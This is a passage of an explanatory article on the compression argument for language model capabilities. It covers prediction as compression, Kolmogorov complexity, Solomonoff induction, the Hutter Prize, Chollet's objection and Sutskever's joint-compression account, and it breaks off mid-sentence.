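# The compression argument for why next-token pretraining produces general capabilities

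## Next-token prediction, code length and the puzzle of general ability

The compression argument is a proposed explanation of why language models can do many things that nobody trained them to do. In information theory, whatever predicts data well can also store them in few bits, and vice versa. According to the argument, a network that can store a large and varied body of text in few bits must have picked up the regularities behind that text, and those regularities are useful for much more than predicting words. AI researcher Jack Rae, OpenAI co-founder and former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and OpenAI's current chief scientist Jakub Pachocki have each put forward a version of it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) writes that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from training "a compressor (or, equivalently, predictor)" on a very large corpus.

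### Pretraining and the puzzle

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the network outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary coming next. Its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine those probabilities, start out random. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the training loop. The network assigns probabilities at each position in a stretch of real text, and a formula turns the probability of the token that actually came next into a penalty, with lower probabilities giving larger penalties. A procedure called backpropagation then calculates how to adjust each weight to make the text slightly more probable. Developers repeat this over an enormous body of text. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer at each step is the token that comes next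 in the document. This process is called next-token pretraining, and it produces a base model.

Chatbots go through a further stage after pretraining, called post-training, which includes reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for successful outputs). Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits reinforcement learning with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants, among other things. But base models, which have not been post-trained, already have considerable ability. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, scored base models on trivia questions, Python programming and school mathematics, none of which the training objective specifies. The prompts included at most a few worked examples.

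In a talk in August 2023, Sutskever explained the puzzle by contrasting pretraining with supervised learning, where a developer trains a model on labelled examples of the task it will perform. By a theorem about supervised learning, low training error almost certainly means low test error if there are enough examples relative to the model's freedom to fit them and the test cases come from the same source. Pretraining has no such guarantee for translation or programming, yet these abilities improve even though the developer optimises only next-token prediction.

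### Why prediction and compression are equivalent

Lossless compression stores data in fewer bits so that a decoder can recover it exactly, as a zip file does. It gives common things short codes and rare things long ones. A code of *n* bits uses up a fraction 1/2ⁿ of all the codes available, so every short code leaves less room for the others. Probabilities are limited in the same way, because they must add up to one. If we set the fraction 1/2ⁿ equal to the probability *p* that the model gives an outcome, that outcome takes −log₂ *p* bits to encode. Everything else here relies on this rule. For example, an outcome with probability 1/2 takes one bit, one with probability 1/8 takes three, and a certain outcome takes none.

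*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the training loss using the sentence "I really like chocolate". If each word is one token, here are the probabilities that two invented models, A and B, give to the actual next token at each step.

| Token | Probability under A | Bits | Probability under B | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1/32 | 5 | 1/16 | 4 |
| really | 1/64 | 6 | 1/32 | 5 |
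| like | 1/8 | 3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| chocolate | 1/256 | 8 | 1/64 | 6 |
| Whole sentence | 1/2²² | 22 | 1/2¹⁶ | 16 |

The probabilities multiply down the column, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum of bits. Model B gives the sentence 64 times the probability that A gives it, and so saves six bits, since 64 is 2⁶. As plain text, at eight bits for each of its 23 characters, the sentence takes 184 bits. (The comparison leaves out the size of the model, to which this section returns below.)

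Arithmetic coding turns such a sum into an actual file. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. For each token, it keeps a slice of the current interval, whose share of that interval equals the probability the model gave the token. The file is a short binary number that identifies the final slice. A decoder with the same model retraces the slices to recover the tokens. According to *Language Modeling is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023), the file is within about two bits of the ideal length, however long the text is, apart from a negligible overhead from rounding.

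Conversely, any compressor defines a predictor. The probability of a text is 2 to the power of minus its compressed length, rescaled if the probabilities sum to less than one. The probability of a next symbol then depends on how much the compressed file grows when that symbol is added to the end of the text. If adding an "e" lengthens the file by one bit and adding a "q" lengthens it by six, the compressor has in effect given "e" a probability of 1/2 and "q" a probability of 1/64.

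Barry (2026), in *Can gzip be a language model?*, generated text with gzip, a standard compression program that has no neural network and mostly works by replacing repeated text with pointers to earlier occurrences. Barry primed it with Shakespeare, then searched for the continuations that added least to the compressed length. The output had speakers' names in the right places and lines such as "Pray now, nocamest thou to a morsel". Gzip is thus a language model, though a poor one, and the equivalence between prediction and compression holds for bad predictors as well as good ones.

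Pretraining and compression have the same target. The penalty in the training loss is −log₂ *p*, up to the base of the logarithm, so each step that reduces the average penalty on a text also shortens the file that arithmetic coding would produce from it. Delétang and colleagues conclude that language model training uses "a maximum-compression objective". Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no lossless code can, on average, use fewer bits than the entropy of the source, which is the average of −log₂ *p* under the true probabilities. Any model whose probabilities differ from the true ones needs extra bits. This minimum is above zero for English text, since many sentences could go on in more than one way, but nobody knows its exact value.

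### Loss, perplexity and bits per character

Loss is the average code length per token under the model. For model B above, the loss is 16 bits over four tokens, or 4 bits per token. Researchers usually use natural logarithms instead of base 2, which multiplies the figure by 0.693 and gives 2.77. Cross-entropy and log-perplexity are other names for the loss.

Perplexity is 2 to the power of the loss in bits, or *e* to the power of the loss in natural units. Model B's perplexity of 16 means its average uncertainty was the same as for a choice among 16 equally likely tokens. Model A, with a loss of 5.5 bits, has a perplexity of about 45.

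These figures depend on how the model splits text into tokens. Suppose a third model uses the same 16 bits to encode the sentence but splits "chocolate" into two tokens. Its loss is 16/5, or 3.2 bits per token, and its perplexity falls to about 9, although the file is no shorter. Huang and colleagues therefore compare models by bits per character, the total code length divided by the number of characters. That is 16/23, or 0.70, however the word is split. Bits per byte is nearly the same measure, and the two are usually equal for plain English text.

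In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its base models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that all 13 were measured on the same held-out data, which came from the company's own codebase and was kept out of training. Since February 2026 the figure has fallen by about 0.156 nats (0.23 bits) per token a year, a 14% yearly drop in perplexity. But OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) records a concern that the published curve may not correct for the change. Loss also depends on the text used, so a loss measured on code may not match one measured on news or poetry.

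### Counting the model itself

A decoder needs the model as well as the compressed file, so the model's size has to count too. Otherwise one could write the whole text into the decoder and send an empty file. In Greene's test, Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, compresses a megabyte of 2026 news articles, published after the model's release, to 0.80 bits per byte, while gzip needs 3.03. But Qwen's weights take up 600 megabytes, and including them brings the total to about 4,800 bits per byte, 600 times the size of the original text. The weights stay the same size as the text grows, so they add less per byte. Greene extrapolates that the model would overtake zstd, a more modern relative of gzip, at around 2.9 gigabytes of news.

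Prequential coding avoids sending the weights at all. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first batch of text with its network, the receiver decodes it, and both then train on that batch in the same way, so their networks still match for the next batch. The total code length is the sum of the losses on the successive batches, or the area under the training curve, plus the length of the short program that does the training. Each batch is encoded before the networks train on it, so memorising a passage shortens the code only if the passage comes up again.

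The method works on real files. Tommy He's *tufazip* (2026) reduces a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 105,388,353 bytes, or 0.84 bits per byte, using a network that starts from a small set of pretrained weights and keeps learning as it compresses. That size includes the starting weights and the decoder. Delétang and colleagues report that gzip reduces the same file to 32.3% of its original size, or about 2.6 bits per byte.

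"Shorter code" can therefore mean either a lower loss on fresh text, with the model taken as given, or a smaller total that includes the model or the program that trains it. Huang and colleagues use the first measure, reasoning that the size of the weights becomes negligible when the model compresses enough text. The theoretical side of the compression argument concerns the shortest complete description of the data, so it requires the second.

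### Kolmogorov complexity

Kolmogorov complexity takes that idea to its limit. For a string *x*, K(*x*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x* and then stops. Compare these two strings of 32 digits:

```
01010101010101010101010101010101
11010001111001010010111001110100
```

A program for the first string can be "print 01 sixteen times". The second looks like the result of coin tosses, and if it has no hidden pattern, the shortest program is "print" followed by the string itself. The difference in program length is small at this size and depends on the programming language, but it becomes clear as the strings grow. A million repetitions of "01" need a program only a few characters longer than before, while the program for two million random digits has to contain all of them. Changing the programming language can shift K(*x*) by at most the length of a translator between the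 two languages, which is the same for every string.

Most strings are like the second one. There are too few short programs to produce every string, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. A compressor can succeed only on data that have some regularity, and text has a great deal.

No algorithm can compute K(*x*) in general. If one existed, a short program could use it to search through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeded a million bits. That program would be far shorter than a million bits, which contradicts the complexity of the string it prints. For the same reason, a string that looks random may have a short program that nobody has found. The digits of pi look random, for example, but a few lines of code generate them. The ideal compressor, which stores any data as their shortest program, is therefore a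 mathematical standard that nobody can build. Every real compressor, including a language model with an arithmetic coder, gives an upper bound on K(*x*), because the compressed file and its decoder together form a program that outputs the data.

### The argument in premises

With these terms in place, the compression argument comes down to five premises.

1. Prediction is compression. To give a text a higher probability is to give it a shorter code, and every lossless code defines a predictor.
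2. Diverse data share structure, and the shortest joint code uses it. Shared structure means the bits saved by compressing two datasets together instead of apart. An English and a French encyclopedia, for instance, report many of the same facts.
3. Training finds codes of that kind. A large network in pretraining gets close enough to the shortest code to pick up the structure that the data share.
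4. Models with shorter codes do better on downstream tasks, the tasks that people care about and that were not themselves the training objective.
5. The ability gained in this way extends to reasoning and to situations unlike those in the training data.

Premise 1 is a theorem that holds for gzip as well as for the largest language model, so it cannot explain why only the language model can write a working program. That explanation has to come from the other four premises, which are the ones in dispute.

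## The claim that better compression is better understanding

Some authors avoid the disputed premises by equating compression with understanding. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin, one of the originators of Kolmogorov complexity, held that "comprehension is compression". In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) find the same idea in information theory and AI research, and they reject it. Johannes Kepler reduced the astronomer Tycho Brahe's records of two decades of planetary observations to three laws. They argue that a clever stenographer could also have made Brahe's records much shorter by abbreviating recurring terms, without helping anyone understand the planets better.

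A defender of Chaitin can answer that Kepler's compression is better, and that its advantage becomes obvious as the book grows. If shorthand halves the old pages, it also halves each new page, so the stenographer's book keeps growing at half the original rate. But Kepler's laws predict most of what the new pages contain, leaving only small corrections to write down. Queloz and Beckmann accept this but still distinguish compression from understanding. In their account, to understand something is to have a mental model of how its parts depend on one another. The model lets us predict things, and we don't need to store what we can predict. Compression is therefore the "representational shadow" of understanding, a result of having the model.

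### Identity, explanation and measurement

The slogan conflates three claims. The identity claim, which is Chaitin's, is that to understand something is to compress it. The explanation claim is that pressure to compress causes a system to understand, or at least to acquire general abilities. The measurement claim is that code length indicates how much a system understands, whatever understanding is and however the system acquired it.

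The explanation claim can be true while the measurement claim is nearly useless. Queloz and Beckmann recount an example from Sutskever that supports the explanation claim, in which a model can reliably predict the culprit's name in a detective story only if it has grasped the facts, lies and motives in the plot. But if there are eight equally likely suspects, naming the right one saves only three bits. A novel of 500,000 characters takes about 400,000 bits at 0.8 bits per character, and another model could save the same three bits by learning how the author uses commas. The measurement claim could also be true without the explanation claim, for instance if larger networks were better at both compression and reasoning for separate reasons.

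Premises 2 and 3 of the compression argument spell out the explanation claim, and premise 4 is a version of the measurement claim. None of the five premises depends on the identity claim, so the argument can hold even if the example of Kepler's stenographer refutes that claim.

### Solomonoff's theory of prediction

The mathematical case for preferring short descriptions goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s. Suppose someone has seen a string of bits *x* and wants to predict the next bit. Many programs produce output that begins with *x*, and they disagree about what comes next. Solomonoff's predictor uses all of them, but gives a program *p* of length |*p*| bits the weight 2^(−|*p*|). The probability of *x* is the total weight of the programs that fit it:

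M(*x*) = Σ 2^(−|*p*|), summed over programs *p* whose output begins with *x*.

Each additional bit of length halves a program's weight. If a 50-bit program and a 60-bit program both fit the data so far, the shorter one has 1,024 times the weight.

*Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning* (2015) describes Solomonoff induction as an optimal way to predict, provided that the data come from a computable probability distribution. Suppose a 100-bit program generates the whole sequence. That program alone contributes 2^(−100) to the probability of every opening stretch, so the sequence can be encoded in at most 100 bits, even if it is a billion bits long. Each time the predictor gives the correct next bit a probability of one half or less, the encoding grows by at least one bit, so this can happen at most 100 times.

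Short programs are scarce, which is another reason to trust one that fits the data. The chance that some 100-bit program reproduces 1,000 coin tosses is at most one in 2^900, so coincidence is a very poor explanation when such a program reproduces 1,000 bits of data.

These guarantees depend on the programming language in which one measures length. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, points out that one can take any random string and add to a language a single short command that prints it. The string then has a tiny complexity in the new language and a huge one in the old. The difference matters less as the data grow, but there is no limit to how large it can be. Nor can anyone run Solomonoff's predictor, which is uncomputable. (Whether trained networks behave at all like it is a matter for a later section.)

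The computer scientist Marcus Hutter combined Solomonoff's predictor with planning to define AIXI, an idealised agent that predicts the results of its actions and chooses those it expects to bring the most reward. In the Hutter Prize's FAQ, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, Hutter names compression and utility maximisation as the key concepts in a formal definition of intelligence. This theory gives compression about as large a role as any does, but compression supplies only the predictions, and the agent still needs a goal and a way to choose actions.

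### Text compression as a test of AI

Matt Mahoney, who works on data compression, turned the theory into a practical proposal in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2006). The paper begins with speech recognition. "Recognize speech" and "reckon eyes peach" sound about the same, so a program that transcribes speech has to estimate which phrase is more likely. A text compressor needs the same estimate to give the more likely phrase the shorter code.

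Mahoney then extends the point to Turing's imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Suppose the machine can compute the exact probability P(*s*) that people would produce any string *s*. It can then calculate the probability of each answer *a* to a question *q* as P(*qa*)/P(*q*) and sample an answer from that distribution. Its answers would have the same distribution as a person's, so the judge could do no better than guess. The argument assumes that the judge and the human contestant share one distribution. Mahoney thinks dropping this assumption makes the machine's task easier, because a judge who expects people to differ will forgive small discrepancies.

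Mahoney (1999), in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that ideal compression is harder than the imitation game, because a machine can win the game by sticking to likely answers but has to get all the probabilities right to compress optimally. Suppose people asked for the colour of a rose say "red" 80% of the time and "white" 20% of the time, and the judge knows this. A machine that always says "red" surprises the judge by 0.32 bits per answer, while real people surprise the judge by 0.72 bits on average, so the machine looks more typical than a person does. But it can't compress people's answers, because it gives "white" a probability of zero and so has no code for it.

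One objection is that people understand text but compress it poorly. Mahoney replies that people are good at the difficult part, which is judging that "roses are red" is more likely than "roses are rod", but they can't repeat their judgments exactly. Decompressing a text requires the same probabilities that were used to compress it. A computer can easily reproduce them, but a second person can't, and neither can the same person on a different day.

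The weakness of Mahoney's argument is that it concerns a perfect model, so it doesn't establish how much ability an imperfect model gains with each bit it saves. The early savings may come mostly from spelling and common phrases. Claude Shannon had people guess text letter by letter and used their guesses to estimate that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. According to Hutter's answers, compressors have already gone well below the upper figure without becoming able to hold a conversation. Mahoney wrote in the 2006 rationale that it was "not known" whether the benchmark would lead to AI.

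### The Hutter Prize

Hutter has offered money for better compression since 2006. The task was at first to compress 100 megabytes of English Wikipedia, and since 2020 it has been a gigabyte. Anyone who beats the record by some percentage receives that percentage of a nominal €500,000. The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* gives the reason for the contest in a sentence: "While intelligence is a slippery concept, file sizes are hard numbers." This is the measurement claim. The latest record it lists, by Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll in September 2024, is 110,793,128 bytes, about a ninth of the original. (The smaller file that *tufazip* produces is not among the listed records.)

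To show why compressing an encyclopedia should take understanding, Hutter removes twelve words from a passage about HTML and XML, two formats for marking up documents. A program that only matches patterns of letters might fill the gaps before "documents" with "HTML" and "XML", because that pairing occurs earlier in the passage. Someone who knows English can also fill in "represented", from the grammar, and "two", by counting the items in the list that follows. Supplying "attribute values" takes an expert in markup languages. A reader who knows more can restore more of the missing words, so more words can be deleted without losing anything.

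The Hutter Prize rules require lossless compression, although human memory keeps the gist and drops the wording. Hutter defends this partly on the grounds that nobody can tell in advance which details are noise. For example, a seemingly random typo such as "y" for "z" may be more common in articles on certain subjects, because the two keys are swapped on some countries' keyboards. A compressor that finds this connection saves bits, but it can't find it if the spelling is corrected first. The rules also count the size of the decompressor, so that nobody can hide the text inside it.

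*Towards a Better Hutter Prize* argues that this last rule has cut the prize off from modern AI. It calculates that if adding a terabyte to a model saves 0.01 bits per byte of text, the addition reduces the total size only when there are more than about 800 terabytes of text to compress. The contest file is one gigabyte. The essay finds that the prize has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in twenty years, and proposes judging entrants on how well they predict future edits to Wikipedia, which they could not have memorised. Entrants would also receive the current champion's predictions and earn credit only for improving on them. The proposal keeps the idea that prediction measures intelligence but drops total description length, the quantity that the theory of short programs is about.

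### Rae's argument

In February 2023, Jack Rae, then a team lead at OpenAI, gave a talk called "Compression for AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Fu (2023) circulated the abstract in *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*. It presents a hypothesis, which Rae dates back more than 70 years, that models which compress their source data better will therefore "learn more fundamental and general capabilities". Rae covers the basics of compression, then claims that large language models, with up to hundreds of billions of parameters, are the best lossless compressors in existence. Rae concludes that the path to optimal compression may bring "persistent limitations" as well as new capabilities.

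Rae's hypothesis is a version of the explanation claim. It describes what a model gains from compression as a set of testable capabilities, so it avoids the dispute over what understanding is.

Addition shows why the shortest description of the data should carry over to new cases. Suppose the data consist of 10,000 sums of two numbers below 1,000. A table of the answers needs 11 bits for each, or 110,000 bits, and doesn't give the answer to any other sum. A program that adds might take 1,000 bits, and it also gets the other 990,000 sums right. With only ten sums in the data, the table would take 110 bits and would be the shorter description. The program is shorter only when there are enough examples, which is one reason for the argument's emphasis on very large bodies of text.

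But a large language model does not look like a short description of anything. Rae's former group at DeepMind built Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they would fill 560 gigabytes.

### Training as a code for the data

Prequential coding, described in the previous section, removes the difficulty, because the sender never transmits the weights. Gu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Learning of Language Models*, state the result as a theorem and credit the proof to Rae. Take a model that trains on a body of text in a single pass, in batches of *B* tokens, and let L_t be its average loss in bits per token on batch *t*, before it has learned from that batch. Then the text has a lossless code of length

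*B* × (L₁ + L₂ + … ) + the length of the training program.

The proof uses the prequential procedure. Arithmetic coding encodes batch *t* in about *B* × L_t bits. The training program includes a fixed method for generating the random starting weights, so the receiver begins with the same network as the sender.

Here are invented losses for two learners on five batches of a million tokens each. The vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so encoding each token takes 16 bits without a model.

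| Batch | Fast learner (bits per token) | Slow learner (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 | 13 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Sum over batches | 37 | 50 |
| Code length with a 1-million-bit program | 38 million bits | 51 million bits |

The uncompressed text takes 80 million bits. Both learners reach the same final loss of 4, but the fast learner's code is 13 million bits shorter.

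Suppose the fast learner has a billion weights of 16 bits each, or 16 billion bits in total. The file contains none of these weights, but the receiver reconstructs them all by decoding the text and training on it, so a file of 38 million bits is enough to rebuild the network. In this sense the network has a short description despite its size. A larger network lengthens the code only if it learns more slowly, and Gu and colleagues note that larger models typically have a smaller summed loss.

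Sequential training requires a lot of computation because the receiver has to repeat the entire training run. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. Hutter mentions a variant that adds one bit for each doubling of the time, but under that rule a program that runs for 30 days is counted as only about 21 bits longer than one that runs for a second. In practice, time matters a great deal. Sequential training would let someone enter a huge network in the Hutter Prize without counting its weights toward the compressed size. Hutter reports that large networks have produced the shortest codes for the contest file this way, but they are too slow for the rules, which allow one processor core and less than 10 gigabytes of memory.

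The theorem shows that a fast-learning model gives a short code for its training text. Gu and colleagues add that a shorter code means the model has captured more of the knowledge in the data, but this remark is not part of the proof. The theorem would hold even for a model that was useless at everything except predicting that text.

### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks that compressing the past is the wrong goal. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from that experience. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce as much of it as they like with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data.

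To measure how far a task demands generalisation, Chollet takes the shortest program that gives the best responses in training, and asks how much one would have to add to it to get a program that works in the test:

generalisation difficulty = K(test solution | training solution) / K(test solution).

The numerator in Chollet's measure of generalisation difficulty is the length of the shortest program that produces the test solution when given the training solution as input. If the shortest training solution already works in the test, the difficulty is zero, and in Chollet's view the task involved no real generalisation. Preparing for an uncertain future is "antagonistic to policy compression", where a policy is a rule for responding to situations, because the shortest policy for the past leaves out everything the past did not require.

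Chollet uses points on a line to show that a very short rule that fits past data can fail on new data. The point −0.75 is labelled "false" and the point 0.15 is labelled "true", so the rule "true if *x* is greater than 0" fits both. But it mislabels a new point, −0.1, whose label is "true". A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearest one would have got it right, since −0.1 is closer to 0.15. Chollet similarly argues that a ten-year-old who had learned only the simplest way to maximise candy up to that age would be badly prepared for later life.

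Gurevich accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is a manifestation of intelligence, but he does not accept the formula, which defines difficulty as a ratio of program lengths. Suppose the numerator is 1 bit and the denominator is 100 bits, so the difficulty is 0.01. In another programming language, both lengths might be a million bits greater, and the difficulty would be almost 1. The objection therefore has to rest on examples like the points on the line.

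The best reply from the compression side is that Chollet's short program compresses the responses, while pretraining compresses the data. A policy can omit information that wasn't needed to produce the responses. A lossless code for the two points and their labels has to preserve −0.75 and 0.15, and anyone who decodes it can still apply the nearest-point method. Hutter similarly argues for keeping apparent noise, because storing it "allows future reconsideration". Solomonoff's predictor also doesn't rely only on the shortest program. It keeps some weight on longer programs that fit the data, and these determine its predictions when the shortest one fails.

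This reply works better for the compressed file than for the model. When pretraining ends, the developer keeps the weights, which are not guaranteed to retain every detail of the text. Chollet's textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, restates the objection in those terms, describing a trained model with frozen parameters as a "backward-looking" database that fits past data but cannot handle a changing future.

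The code that comes from training provides a second answer, though, because it rewards learning speed. The fast and slow learners in the table reach the same skill, but the fast one needs less experience, so it would also score higher under Chollet's definition. The two standards still differ, because the summed loss covers text from one source, while Chollet wants tasks that the developers did not foresee and a discount for built-in knowledge.

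Chollet designed a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to test for this kind of ability. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids related by a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) tried to solve the puzzles by compression alone. Their system, CompressARC, trains a new network of 76,000 weights on each puzzle for about 20 minutes to minimise the approximate length of a program that prints the known grids. The program must also print the missing grid, but with any content, and CompressARC submits that grid as its answer. It solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles without training on any other puzzle. A conventional network trained only on the same example pairs solved 0.75%.

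That is evidence against the view that a short description of past data generally leaves out what is needed for a new case. It is weaker evidence that compression caused the result, because Liao and Gu designed the network by hand to treat rotated, reflected and recoloured puzzles alike, and used the public training puzzles to guide the design. Chollet would count those choices as built-in knowledge. The conventional network did not have the same design, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the design from the effect of seeking a short description. Systems built on pretrained language models have scored 87.5% on the benchmark, using vastly more data.

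## Why compressing different data together extracts what they share

The fast learner in the previous section is good at predicting more text of the same kind. The puzzle is why language models are also good at tasks that make up a tiny part of their training text, or none of it, such as a set of programming problems. The compression argument therefore needs a reason why a short code for one body of data should help with another. Sutskever offered one in *An Observation on Generalization*, his August 2023 talk at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley. The talk is the main source for premise 2, that diverse data share structure and the shortest joint code uses it.

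### The guarantee that supervised learning has

Sutskever wanted a guarantee for unsupervised learning, which uses data without labels, to match the one for supervised learning. The supervised proof takes about three lines. Suppose a developer picks a classifier from a finite set of |F| candidates. For any one candidate, the chance that its error rate on *n* random examples is more than *t* below its true error rate is at most e^(−nt²). The chance that this happens to at least one candidate is then at most

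|F| × e^(−nt²).

A classifier with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each can take 2^16,000 forms, or about e^11,090. With ten million labelled examples and *t* = 0.04, nt² is 16,000. The chance that any of these forms has an error on new cases from the same source more than four percentage points above its training error is therefore at most e^(−4,910), which is effectively zero. This bound covers whichever classifier training produces.

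A similar theorem can connect the loss on training text to the loss on new text, but not to a translation score. No guarantee can hold for all data either. As Sutskever noted, an unsupervised algorithm trained on fair coin tosses has no structure to learn, so any explanation of pretraining has to assume something about the data.

### Distribution matching

Sutskever started from a kind of unsupervised learning that he thinks has to work, and breaking a substitution cipher is an example. The cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another one throughout a message. A codebreaker with a long enciphered message and a shelf of English books can find the key without being told any of the letters, because the right key turns the message into text with the statistics of English and almost every wrong key produces gibberish.

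The general method is called distribution matching. Given two sources, X and Y, and no examples that pair items from one with items from the other, the goal is to find a function F such that F(X) has the same distribution as Y. In translation, X could be a collection of English sentences and Y a collection of French ones. Long sentences can differ in so many ways that few functions would make the English collection closely match the distribution of the French one, and a good translator is one of them.

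Sutskever, Jozefowicz and colleagues tried this on small problems in *Towards Principled Unsupervised Learning* (2015). Their network solved ciphers on letters and on the 1,000 most common words without any paired examples. In a harder test, they replaced each letter of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* with a digit, and each digit with a picture of that digit written by hand. They then trained a classifier so that sequences of 20 outputs would look like sequences of 20 digits from the converted text. This alone didn't produce an accurate classifier. The error rate was 72% when they added two labelled pictures and 4.7% when they added four.

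The method was sensitive to differences between the sources. When the team used English and Spanish books, the network failed to match words with similar meanings. *Unsupervised Speech Recognition via Segmental Empirical Output Distribution Matching* (2018) found a milder version of the problem. A system that learned to recognise speech sounds without transcripts did nearly as well as a supervised one when its language model was built from transcripts of the same recordings. When the transcripts came from a separate set of recordings, the gap grew, with an error rate of 40.1% for the unsupervised system and 31.1% for the supervised one.

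Sutskever's claim that distribution matching has to work is also stronger than the 2015 paper supports. The paper says only that the method is "nearly guaranteed" to help when the outputs are rich enough and a very accurate function exists. The correct function always matches the distribution, but a wrong one may match it too. If Y consists of fair coin tosses, for example, a function that swaps heads and tails matches perfectly. One of the paper's networks learned to unscramble pictures of digits but returned them as negatives.

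Pretraining doesn't fit this framework, because no simple function turns web pages into solved programming problems. Sutskever and colleagues dismissed density modelling, the family of methods that includes next-token prediction, because it has "no knowledge of the supervised tasks". But their paper also contains an early version of the later argument. It describes a model of two data sources that has one shared part and a separate part for each source. If the separate parts are small, the model has to put whatever the sources have in common into the shared part, because storing it twice would waste capacity.

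### Compressing two files together

The central thought experiment of the 2023 talk has two files, X and Y. Compress each on its own, then join them end to end and compress the result. A good enough compressor will use patterns in X to shorten the code for Y, so the joint file should be no longer than the two separate ones combined:

C(X and Y together) ≤ C(X) + C(Y).

The difference between the two sides is the space saved by structure the compressor found in both datasets. Let X be the pretraining text and Y the data for a task. Anything in X that makes Y more predictable adds to this saving, even though nobody specified which task mattered.

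Distribution matching is a special case of joint compression. Suppose X is English text and Y is a different English text encrypted with a substitution cipher. There are 26! possible keys, so specifying one takes about 88 bits. A compressor that has learned the regularities of English from X can reuse them on Y for about 88 extra bits, while a compressor that has only Y must encode those regularities from scratch.

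How much a real compressor saves depends on the compressor as well as the files. Gzip can refer back only to the previous 32 kilobytes, so if X and Y are identical megabytes of random data, it saves almost nothing by compressing them together. A better program would store the megabyte once and add an instruction to repeat it. Sutskever uses the ideal compressor to define shared structure as a property of the files alone.

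### The ideal compressor and its regret

The ideal compressor stores X as its shortest program, of length K(X). For any computable compressor C,

K(X) ≤ |C(X)| + K(C) + a constant,

where |C(X)| is the length of C's output and K(C) is the length of the shortest program for C itself. This is the upper bound that every real compressor gives, since C's program and its output together print X. If a compressor has a 100,000-bit program and reduces a file to a million bits, for instance, K(X) is at most about 1.1 million bits.

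Sutskever states the result in terms of regret, the number of extra bits a compressor uses compared with the best alternative. The ideal compressor's regret against any other compressor is at most the length of the other compressor's program plus a constant. The bound must include the program's length because the program could have all of X built into it.

To bring in a second file, let K(Y|X) be the length of the shortest program that outputs Y when it can read X for free. This is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity of Y given X. If Y is X written backwards, K(Y|X) is the length of a short instruction to reverse the file, however long and random X is. If X is irrelevant to Y, the program can ignore it, so K(Y|X) is never more than a constant above K(Y). The same proof as before gives

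K(Y|X) ≤ |C(Y|X)| + K(C) + a constant.

Sutskever regards this as a solution to unsupervised learning, though only in principle, because nobody can compute K(Y|X). An algorithm that reached K(Y|X) would get as much help from X as any reasonably short program could. He said its user could be confident that nobody had made better use of the unlabelled data.

Mahmud and Ray proved a closely related result in 2007, in *Transfer Learning using Kolmogorov Complexity*. They considered a learner that has finished some earlier tasks *t* and gives each hypothesis *h* about a new task the weight 2^(−K(h|t)). The bound on its prediction errors is at most a constant worse than the bound for any other computable method of transfer, or for a learner that ignores the earlier tasks. They called this unexpected because researchers generally believed that transfer from unrelated tasks does harm.

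They also used decision trees to test 12 transfers between ordinary datasets, and none made the results worse. On a dataset about *E. coli* bacteria, the error rate fell from 20.6% to 10.2% when the learner was first trained on German credit records. But their practical substitute for K compared only the shapes of the trees, so the learner probably got a better estimate of how large a tree to grow rather than any information about bacteria.

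### From one file given another to both at once

A pretraining run doesn't match the conditional version very well. A network can't take trillions of tokens as an input and consult them while it works on Y, but it can train on them. Sutskever therefore needs a link between compressing Y given X and compressing X and Y together. The link is the chain rule for Kolmogorov complexity:

K(X,Y) = K(X) + K(Y|X), up to a logarithmic term.

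Half of this is easy to prove. The shortest program for X, followed by the shortest program that gets from X to Y, will output both, with a few extra bits to mark where the first program ends. The other half is that no program that outputs both can be much shorter. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) calls this "a hard result", which Kolmogorov and Leonid Levin found independently around 1967. Sutskever skipped the proof in his talk, but its main idea is short.

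Suppose the shortest program for the pair (X, Y) has 10,000 bits. Fewer than 2^10,001 pairs have programs that short, and we can list them by running all such programs side by side. Suppose X is the first member of 2^2,000 of these pairs. Given X, we can identify Y by its position among them, which takes 2,000 bits. At most 2^8,001 strings can be the first member of that many pairs, so X's position in a list of those strings takes about 8,001 bits. The two positions add up to about 10,000 bits. If X were the first member of more pairs, Y's position would take more bits and X's would take that many fewer, so the total would stay the same.

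It follows that the shared structure of X and Y is

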